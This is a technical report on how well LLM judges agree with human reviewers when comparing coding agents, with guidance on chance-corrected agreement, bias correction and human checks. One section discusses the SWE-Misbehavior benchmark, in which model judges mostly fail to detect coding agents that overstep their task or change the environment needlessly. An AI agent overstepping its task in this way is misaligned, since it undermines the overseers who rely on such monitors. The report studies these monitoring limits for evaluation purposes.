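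Suppose nine reviewers and a judge each pick the better of two programs 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two reviewers agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). The majority of the nine is right 95% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority on about 73% of pairs. Comparing these two agreement rates makes the judge look ten points better than a reviewer, although they are equally accurate. A fair baseline measures how often each reviewer agrees with the majority of the other eight. With ties broken at random, this baseline is about 71%, which removes nearly all of the judge's apparent lead.

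He and colleagues applied this correction to ratings from three earlier studies, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that counts near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement. In one of the studies, nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. A student scored 0.40 against the median of the other eight, while the judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.28 against the students' median. The judge had seemed to do better than people because its score was compared with the students' agreement with one another, which was only 0.23. The gap between 0.28 and 0.40 was not statistically significant on so few snippets, but the corrected comparison does not support the claim that the judge did better than a person.

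Crupi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4-turbo came closest to people among the models they tried as judges of code summaries. On whether a summary of Java code covered what the code does, it scored 0.58 against the pooled label, compared with a human baseline of 0.84.

Judges' apparent strength on the items that people dispute most is, too, mostly an artefact of how those items are selected. On the Java summaries where all three raters gave different scores for coverage, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45 and the human baseline was 0.02. Those summaries were selected because the raters disagreed about them, so the raters are bound to look bad there, while the judge's scores had no part in the selection. When the researchers put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to pick the disputed summaries, that person showed a similar lead.

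Newer models did not consistently agree better with people. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rated the same material, and each came closer to the pooled labels than the older judge in at most four of nine comparisons. On readability they scored 0.17 to 0.19, below Mistral Large. The test is somewhat unfair to them, because each older judge was the best of several on the same ratings, and the newer models used prompts that had suited the older ones. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a stronger model will agree better with people. None of the items were changes to a codebase, so the figures themselves don't apply to coding comparisons.

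### Studies that found high agreement

Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each judged all 852 points in *SLR-Eval* three times. A single model verdict matched a human reviewer's 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74, which is practically the same as the agreement between the two human reviewers. The comparison is fair because it sets one model verdict against one person's. The majority verdict of the nine agreed with one reviewer on 92.4% of points and with the other on 89.7%.

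When the panel was wrong, it was nearly always too strict. The two human reviewers agreed on 763 points, and the panel contradicted them on 32 of them, each time withholding credit that both reviewers had given. Strictness, like leniency, does little harm to a comparison if it affects both agents equally.

The researchers also checked whether the judges' marks put two agents in the same order as the humans' marks did. The order matched one reviewer's on 12 of 14 tasks and the other's on 11 of 14. This is the closest any of the high-agreement studies comes to a head-to-head comparison, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval for 12 out of 14 runs from 60% to 96%. Many of the pairs were also probably easy to put in order, since nine of the 14 included Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored less than half as much on the full benchmark as either of the other two agents at the same effort setting. Two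 of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were marking their own work as well as other agents'.

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests code closer to the kind this report covers. Agents built complete programs, mostly in C++, from a written specification, and a model then checked each repository for breaches of explicit rules, such as the use of a forbidden library. The model's answers matched the majority of several human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The raw agreement is lower than in *SLR-Eval*, but the kappa is nearly as high because chance agreement was only about 49%. The paper also reports a strong correlation between the model's readability scores and people's. Both results use pooled human labels, which makes the judge look better, and the paper gives no human baseline for comparison.

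*SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why agreement rates need correcting for chance. It tested whether models can tell when a coding agent has overstepped its task. Three annotators read the logs of 200 agent runs and answered four questions about each. The table shows how often each judge matched the annotators' majority, with kappa, which corrects for chance, in brackets.

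| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it do what the instructions asked? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it change the environment needlessly? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

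Do and colleagues describe agreement as strong on every question except the one about instructions. After correction for chance, only Gemini's result on which files the agent read is strong, out of twelve results. On changes to the environment, Claude agreed with the annotators 98% of the time, which leaves four disagreements in 200 runs. Its kappa on that question is negative, and with violations this rare, that is possible only if Claude and the annotators never flagged the same run. A judge that always answered "no violation" would therefore have agreed with the annotators at least as often as Claude did.

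According to the paper, kappa is unreliable when one answer is very rare, because its value then depends on a handful of cases. That is a good reason not to conclude that the judges are useless at these checks. But there is still no evidence that they can do them, and the benchmark relies on Gemini 3 Flash to count such violations in thousands of runs.

The question about instructions matters most for comparing coding agents, since a judge first has to decide whether each result does what the task asked. On that question, Gemini agreed only weakly with human reviewers (kappa 0.37), and the other two judges did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the long logs, in which the judge had to follow every action from start to finish. A judge that reads two diffs has an easier task, so it may do better.

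### Real developers' choices

The least encouraging results come from *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, which tested 13 judges with a framework called TRACE. The judges had to predict which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had chosen while working, with about 500 choices in each of three settings. In completion, the developer picked one of two snippets to insert in a file. In editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two edited versions. In chat, the developer chose between two answers to a programming question.

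Each judge saw every pair in both orders. For each setting, the table shows the judge that did best when the researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same after the swap. The next column shows that judge's score when a reversed verdict counts as an error. The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators picked the developer's choice.

| Setting | Best judge | Consistent verdicts only | Reversals counted as errors | Human annotators |
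|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic 70B | 56.1% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 24.4% | 70.0% |

On the scale used for MT-Bench above, the highest accuracies on consistent verdicts correspond to kappas of about 0.36, 0.12 and 0.35. Guessing gives 50% in the first column of figures but only 25% in the second, where a judge has to be right in both orders. In the chat setting, Atla Selene 1 does no better than guessing in the second column. It gave the same verdict in both orders on only about a third of the pairs, so its 67.4% covers a small and possibly easy part of the data. GPT-5 mini would have been a far better choice there, with 65.6% accuracy on its consistent verdicts and 57.6% when reversals counted as errors.

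The human column deserves limited weight. It uses only 30 examples per setting, so the 70.0% for chat is 21 out of 30, with a 95% interval from 52% to 83%. It also compares a group of annotators with one developer, while each judge had to predict the developer's choice on its own. A group's majority is usually a better predictor than one of its members, so a single human colleague would probably score lower. On chat, the data don't show that people did better than the judges' consistent verdicts. On editing, even a group of people missed the developer's choice in 10 of 30 cases. No judge could be expected to do very well, because the choice depended partly on things only the developer knew.

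To find out what the judges got wrong, the researchers had a model compare the two options in every pair on a list of qualities, such as clarity or error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights of each quality. The weights differed significantly for eight qualities. In code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the logic was right and too little to whether it was explicit. In edits, they gave too little weight to clarity. In chat, they gave too much weight to long explanations, while developers preferred solutions that suited their specific problem.

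In one example, a developer wanted a function that counts, for each day, how many consecutive days just before it had a share price no higher than that day's. One completion handled the first day explicitly, and the other, which was shorter, left it to the general loop. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred the shorter completion, but the developer inserted the explicit one.

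The judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest. Current models may do better, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did poorly on readability, so the improvement can't be assumed without checking.

### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the difference comes from how explicit the question is. Agreement is highest on questions whose answers someone has written down, such as whether a list mentions a particular flaw, whether a repository uses a banned library or whether an agent opened a given file. The developers in the TRACE data, by contrast, never said what they were looking for.

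Judges can do badly even when the question is explicit. In *SWE-Misbehavior*, the agents had written instructions, and judges were still poor at telling whether they had followed them. Differences in taste don't explain every low figure either. People agreed closely on whether the Java summaries covered the code (0.84), but GPT-4-turbo's agreement with them reached only 0.58.

Close calls also lower agreement. In the study by He and colleagues, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes developers attach to code changes, described those changes. When all six gave the same score, GPT-4 scored 0.87 against the pooled label. When their scores spanned one point, it scored 0.51, and when they spanned two or more, it scored 0.15. In *SLR-Eval*, the panel matched the two reviewers on 95.8% of the points where they agreed. On the 89 points where they disagreed, it sided with the stricter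 reviewer 56 times and the more lenient one 33 times.

This matters a lot for comparing two good agents, because most of their results on routine work will be close. The amount of code that differs doesn't reliably show which pairs are close. In the TRACE data, two competing completions typically differed by about five lines and two chat answers by more than a hundred, yet the best judges' consistent verdicts were almost equally accurate in both settings.

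Another possible explanation is that people can run the code and judges often can't. Evidence for this comes from BigCodeArena, a platform launched in 2025 where people try out two generated programs before voting for one. Most of the models tested as judges predicted the votes better when they also received the results of running the code. Those results should help when the disagreement is about whether a program works, but they would do little for the disagreements in TRACE, where judges already gave too much weight to correct logic and too little to clarity. The judges of agent logs could see what every command had returned, but still misjudged whether the agent had followed its instructions.

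The evidence that explicit questions and close calls affect agreement is stronger than the evidence that running code does, but no study here varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The factors also overlap, since people disagree less when the question is explicit. A team can't make two good patches less alike, but it can tell the judge exactly what its reviewers care about.

### Agreement with tests is not agreement with people

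Some studies measure judges' accuracy without human reviewers. The average accuracy of about 70% on CodeJudgeBench, for example, measures how well judges can spot a broken program by reading it, not how well they assess qualities the tests don't cover.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR's review by project maintainers, found that the share of AI-written changes the maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. Failing the tests was a much more reliable sign of the maintainers' decision than passing them. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed change for only one of those problems.

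The tests also didn't show a difference in code quality between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed them on 63 of 95 tasks and GPT-5 on 61, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, such as following a project's conventions. A judge that predicted test results perfectly would have rated the two models about equal and missed the difference in quality that the maintainers noticed.

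Human reviewers are also a noisy standard. The maintainers rated about 85% of the already merged human changes as at least four fifths of the way to being ready but accepted only 68%, so many of the rejections must have been over final details. METR divides its results by that 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. But the 68% comes from only 47 changes and has a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, and with it the adjusted score could be between about 42% and 63%.

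The study also had only one maintainer review each change, so it doesn't show how often two maintainers of the same project would agree. Without that figure, nobody can say how well a model judge should do on this kind of work. A judge that disagreed with a maintainer on a quarter of the changes might be as good as a second maintainer, or worse.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to remove some of this noise in its FrontierCode benchmark by having maintainers write down their standards first. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and lesser quality criteria. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

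One task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so no test of the output would have caught this. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, each long warning would be split in two. The maintainer treated this as a blocker. A judge asked only a general question about quality could easily miss such a detail, but a judge told to look for it is answering a question much like those in *SLR-Eval*.

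FrontierCode also avoids using a model where a program can do the checking. For example, it runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. A model reviews the diff only for things like readability and convention. Before a task is accepted, its author has to write a deliberately bad solution designed to earn a passing score, a good solution unlike the official one, and four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them.

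This is the most thorough attempt so far to put maintainers' judgment into a form that a model can apply. It is hard to tell whether it succeeds, because the launch post gives no figure for how often the model's marks match a maintainer's. Cognition reports 81% fewer misclassified solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro, but that figure compares two benchmarks and is weak evidence of how accurately the model does its share of the grading.

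Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version, and it separates the models more clearly. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. The wider gap could come from the stricter criteria, the larger tasks or both. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition had to depart from the change the project had merged, often because that change contained subtle errors. This fits METR's finding that merged code often falls short of maintainers' own standards.

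Few teams can spend 40 hours on a task. In a much quicker version, the team writes down, before running the agents, the two or three things that would make its reviewers reject a change to that part of the code, and puts them in the judge's prompt.

### Whole repositories, compared in pairs

In a head-to-head comparison, a judge has to choose between two changes to a repository, or two complete repositories, in a way that competent people would agree with. Each study in this section covers part of that task.

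| Study | What the judge assessed | In pairs? | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | Flaws and fixes in design proposals | No, but the scores give an order | Two human reviewers |
| *ProjDevBench* | Whole repositories | No | Majority of human annotators |
| *SWE-Misbehavior* | Logs of agents' runs | No | Majority of three annotators |
| *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases* | Completions, edits and chat answers | Yes | The developer's own choice |
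| CodeJudgeBench | Answers to programming tasks | Yes | Tests |
| *FrontierCode 2.0* | Changes to repositories | No | Criteria written by maintainers |

None of these studies had model judges compare two pieces of repository work and then checked their choices against human reviewers' choices. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed changes to real repositories, but they reviewed them one at a time, and there were no model judges to compare them with.

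It is hard to guess which published figure would be closest for a team's own comparisons. A good judge might do nearly as well as a second reviewer at telling whether a patch breaks something or ignores part of the request, because those faults are fairly explicit. Deciding which of two working patches will be easier to maintain is much more like the choices in the TRACE data, where the best judges' consistent verdicts were right 56% to 68% of the time. The mix of these two kinds of pair depends on the team's tasks and on how evenly matched the two agents are.

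## Checking a judge against human reviews and correcting the result

To learn how well its judge agrees with its own reviewers, a team has to ask those reviewers to compare some of the same pairs, because it can't get this from published agreement figures. The team can also use the reviewers' answers to correct the win rate for the judge's errors, although with a small sample the corrected figure may be too uncertain to use.

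### Running the human check

1. Have a script draw pairs at random from the comparison, then add extra close calls, such as pairs on which the judge sessions split. Don't tell the reviewers which pairs are which.
2. Find two reviewers who are qualified to merge changes to that code. Give them the same plain copies the judges received, without names, and show each pair to them in opposite orders.
3. Let them build and run both versions, then ask them the question the judges answered, with the same definition of a tie.
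4. Have each reviewer write down an answer and the main reasons before they talk. They can then settle their disagreements or ask a third reviewer, but keep the original answers, which show how often two people agree.
5. Only then open the model's verdicts.

The extra close calls show how the judge does on the hardest pairs, but they also make it look worse than it is, so each pair needs a weight. Suppose the judge sessions were unanimous on 300 of 400 pairs and split 3–1 on the other 100, and the reviewers look at 30 of each. Each reviewed unanimous pair then represents 10 pairs, and each reviewed split pair about 3.3. If the reviewers agree with the judge on 27 unanimous pairs and 18 split ones, the raw agreement is 75%. The weighted figure is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60%, or 82.5%. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends this by choosing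 items for human labelling in proportion to how uncertain the models are about them, then reweighting.

If the two reviewers often disagree, the question is probably too vague. Jarmak recommends revising the criteria and trying them on fresh items until people can apply them consistently. The final check must use pairs that the team did not use to write or tune the judge's prompt.

Reviewers' written reasons help a team tell whether a judge's preference is a bias or one that the reviewers share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted a judge's rankings of machine-written summaries to remove the influence of length. The adjusted rankings were worse at finding the best summaries, because the human raters had also tended to prefer longer ones. Similarly, if reviewers say they chose a fix for its extra tests, a judge that favors longer fixes may be right.

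### Two judges with the same agreement rate

An agreement rate doesn't show which contestant the judge's errors favour. If a judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, its errors on the other 30% could all favour A or all favour B. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. So if this judge picks A in 65% of pairs, people might prefer A in anywhere from 35% to 95% of them.

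Two separate rates narrow this down. Let s be the chance that the judge picks A when people prefer A, and f the chance that it picks A when people prefer B. They correspond to the two acceptance rates in Jain and colleagues' fitted correction. If people prefer A in a share h of pairs and the judge picks A in a share q, the same equation gives

h = (q − f)/(s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening, where a test also misses some cases and raises some false alarms. It works only if s is larger than f. If the two are equal, the judge picks A equally often whichever program people prefer, so its verdicts contain no information about that preference.

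Suppose the 65% win rate in the 40-task example came from 26 wins, 14 losses and no ties. The table shows what that rate would mean with two different judges.

| | Even-handed judge | Judge that leans towards A |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A when people prefer A (s) | 70% | 85% |
| Picks A when people prefer B (f) | 30% | 45% |
| Agrees with people | 70% | 70% |
| Share of pairs in which people prefer A (h) | 87.5% | 50% |

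For the even-handed judge, h is (0.65 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30), or 87.5%. A is usually better, so the judge has more chances to err against A, and its errors hide most of A's lead. For the judge that leans towards A, h is (0.65 − 0.45)/(0.85 − 0.45), or 50%, so A has no lead. The win rate and the agreement rate are the same in both cases.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The test used a tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates, and the correction moved the average win-rate estimate for each of the six models closer to the human figure.

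The rates s and f must apply to the same unit as the win rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer-service agents, notes that its own illustration of the formula mixes units. The same mistake is easy to make with the four-session protocol. Suppose single verdicts are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. The protocol's verdicts on decided tasks are then right about 94% of the time. If A wins 65% of decided tasks, the correct calculation uses s = 0.94 and f = 0.06 and gives a corrected win rate of 67%. Using the single-verdict rates of 0.75 and 0.25 would give 80%.

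### What a sample of 50 pairs can show

Nobody knows s and f exactly, and errors in them make the corrected figure less certain. Lee and colleagues use this approximate formula:

variance of h = [q(1 − q)/n + h² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/m₂] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of pairs that only the judge has reviewed. People reviewed a separate set of pairs and preferred A in m₁ of them and B in m₂.

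Suppose the two models do 50 more tasks of the same kind, the judge that leans towards A compares the results, and people review all 50 pairs. They prefer A in 25 and B in 25. The uncertainty grows in two steps:

- The uncorrected win rate has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/40), or 7.5 percentage points. Dividing by s − f, which is 0.4, raises it to 18.9 points.
- The uncertainty in s and f raises it again, to 24.3 points.

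The 95% interval for the human preference therefore runs from 2% to 98%. With the even-handed judge, it runs from about 39% to 100%, which also includes an even split. So with 50 reviews, the correction cannot distinguish the two cases in the table, although their central estimates are 37.5 points apart.

The team would do better to ignore the judge and use only the 50 human answers, which give a 50% preference for A, with a standard error of 7.1 points and an interval of 36% to 64%. Even if the judge compared an unlimited number of further pairs, the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 15 points. People who can review 50 pairs could instead have reviewed all 40 in the original comparison.

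Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using human answers alone. If the contestants are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate whichever program people prefer, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

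A team can estimate the interval by resampling instead of using the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when using GPT-5.4 to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The study redrew the papers and the judge's two error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a coding comparison, the team would redraw tasks instead of papers.

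### Prediction-powered inference

A better way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to start from the human answers and use the judge's verdicts only to refine them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this approach, and a later version adds a weight, λ, for how far to rely on the judge:

human preference = people's share for A in the sample + λ × (judge's share for A in the other pairs − judge's share for A in the sample)

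Suppose a comparison has 550 pairs and people review a random 50. They prefer A in 25 (50%). The judge picks A in 34 of the same 50 pairs (68%), but in 65% of the other 500. A seems to have done slightly better in the sample than in the other pairs, so the human figure should come down. With λ = 0.4, it falls by 0.4 × 3 points, from 50% to 48.8%.

The judge's lean towards A affects both of its shares, so it cancels out. Software sets λ according to how closely the verdicts follow the human answers. If the verdicts and the human answers are unrelated, λ is close to zero and the result is close to the human share. Ties can count as half in both the human answers and the judge's verdicts.

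How much human work it saves depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's preferences. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the share of human labels saved is about the square of that correlation, provided that the judge has seen far more pairs than people have. With evenly matched contestants and an even-handed judge, the savings are:

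| Judge agrees with people | Correlation | Human reviews saved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% |

The judge that leans towards A would save about 18% of the human reviews, so 50 reviews with it would be as informative as about 61 without it. If the judge had only 40 pairs without human reviews, the saving would fall to 8%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore worth using when the judge is already good and the comparison has hundreds of pairs, but it does little for a comparison of 40.

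Dorner and colleagues give a reason not to expect much larger savings when comparing frontier models. They prove that if the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the score of the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels. The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, which may be true of some code. But in their MT-Bench data, using GPT-4 as the judge saved less than half of the labels for every model.

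*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treating 10% of the votes as the human sample. The 90% intervals from tuned prediction-powered inference were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have saved no human work.

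The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if people prefer A more often in the reviewed pairs than in the rest of the comparison, as long as s and f stay the same. Prediction-powered inference became biased in that situation in Lee and colleagues' simulations. If the reviewed pairs are a random part of the comparison, prediction-powered inference is the better choice. If the reviews come from an earlier set of tasks, the Rogan–Gladen correction is safer, but it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets. That assumption fails if one set has more close calls.

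Either way, the human reviews remain the main cost. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* puts the labelling behind Jain and colleagues' correction at about 200 person-hours.

### When to repeat the check

**A new judge version.** A newer model is not necessarily a stricter or better judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of several models gave the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and on a larger set, their scores fell on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold for 33% of proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each one, so someone who read only the reasons would not have noticed the fault. These judges scored one item at a time, and a judge that chooses between two programs may change less between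 versions.

A new version of the judge doesn't need new human reviews if the team has kept the old pairs. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of human-labelled items. The items and labels never change, so any shift in the scores must come from the judge. Running four sessions on 50 stored pairs takes 200 calls, about as many as Zhang and Yang's check.

The rates s and f describe a judge's errors on one pair of contestants, and they can be very different when a new contestant replaces one of the pair. In Chen and colleagues' data, when GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, s was 0.82 and f was 0.36. When it judged Claude against Qwen3-235B, s was 0.64 and f was 0.50, so the verdicts carried little information. Each estimate rests on fewer than 50 votes, so part of the difference may be chance.

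Reusing old error rates can make a result less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw marks showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points (interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so no single pair of rates fitted both models. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model showed Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true 4.8-point lead.

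A judge can fail on one kind of task and cope with another. The same version of Mistral Small that gave nearly every proposal one score could still tell good from bad in 48 code-review items. A check on bug fixes is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will do on database migrations, and a new kind of task needs its own check. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that even an unchanged judge may agree with people less as the mix of cases shifts. Jarmak would also repeat the check after any change to the rubric or the format of the answers, including a rewording meant only to make the prompt clearer.

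### When people should decide

Some results are too fragile for any correction, and people should review the pairs themselves. Three warning signs are easy to check:

- **Many verdicts change with the order.** In the original example, A led by 12 tasks. If 12 or more further pairs had reversed when the judge saw them in the other order, those pairs alone could have erased the lead.
- **The judges split by model family.** If OpenAI's models prefer GPT's code and Anthropic's prefer Claude's, the result depends on how many judges of each kind are on the panel.
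- **The lead is smaller than the judge's measured bias.** In the 550-pair example, the judge picked A in 68% of the reviewed pairs and people in 50%, a bias of 18 points. A win rate of 65% is only 15 points above an even split, so the bias could account for all of it.

The measured bias is uncertain, by about 14 points either way in that example, so even a lead slightly larger than the bias may not be real. When people can't review every pair, they should start with the pairs that could change the decision, and the team should report the result as undecided until they have reviewed those.

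### What to publish

A reader can't judge a comparison from its win rate and a claim that the judge "agrees with humans". The word "human" also needs checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that experts had scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in its test set. A model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39, so most of the paper's agreement figures measure agreement with a model. Fiedler's reporting checklist covers the statistics of a corrected result. Together with the details of the contest, a published comparison should disclose:

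- the exact models, harnesses and settings, the source and number of the tasks, the runs per task, and any runs left out
- the judge's version and prompt, what it could see and run, and any connection to the contestants' makers
- wins, losses, real ties and order reversals, separately for each judge
- how many pairs people reviewed, how the team chose them, who the reviewers were, whether they knew the authors or the verdicts, and how often they agreed with each other
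- s and f for this pair of contestants, with intervals
- the win rate before and after any correction, the method, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes
- the code pairs and verdicts themselves, or the reason for withholding them
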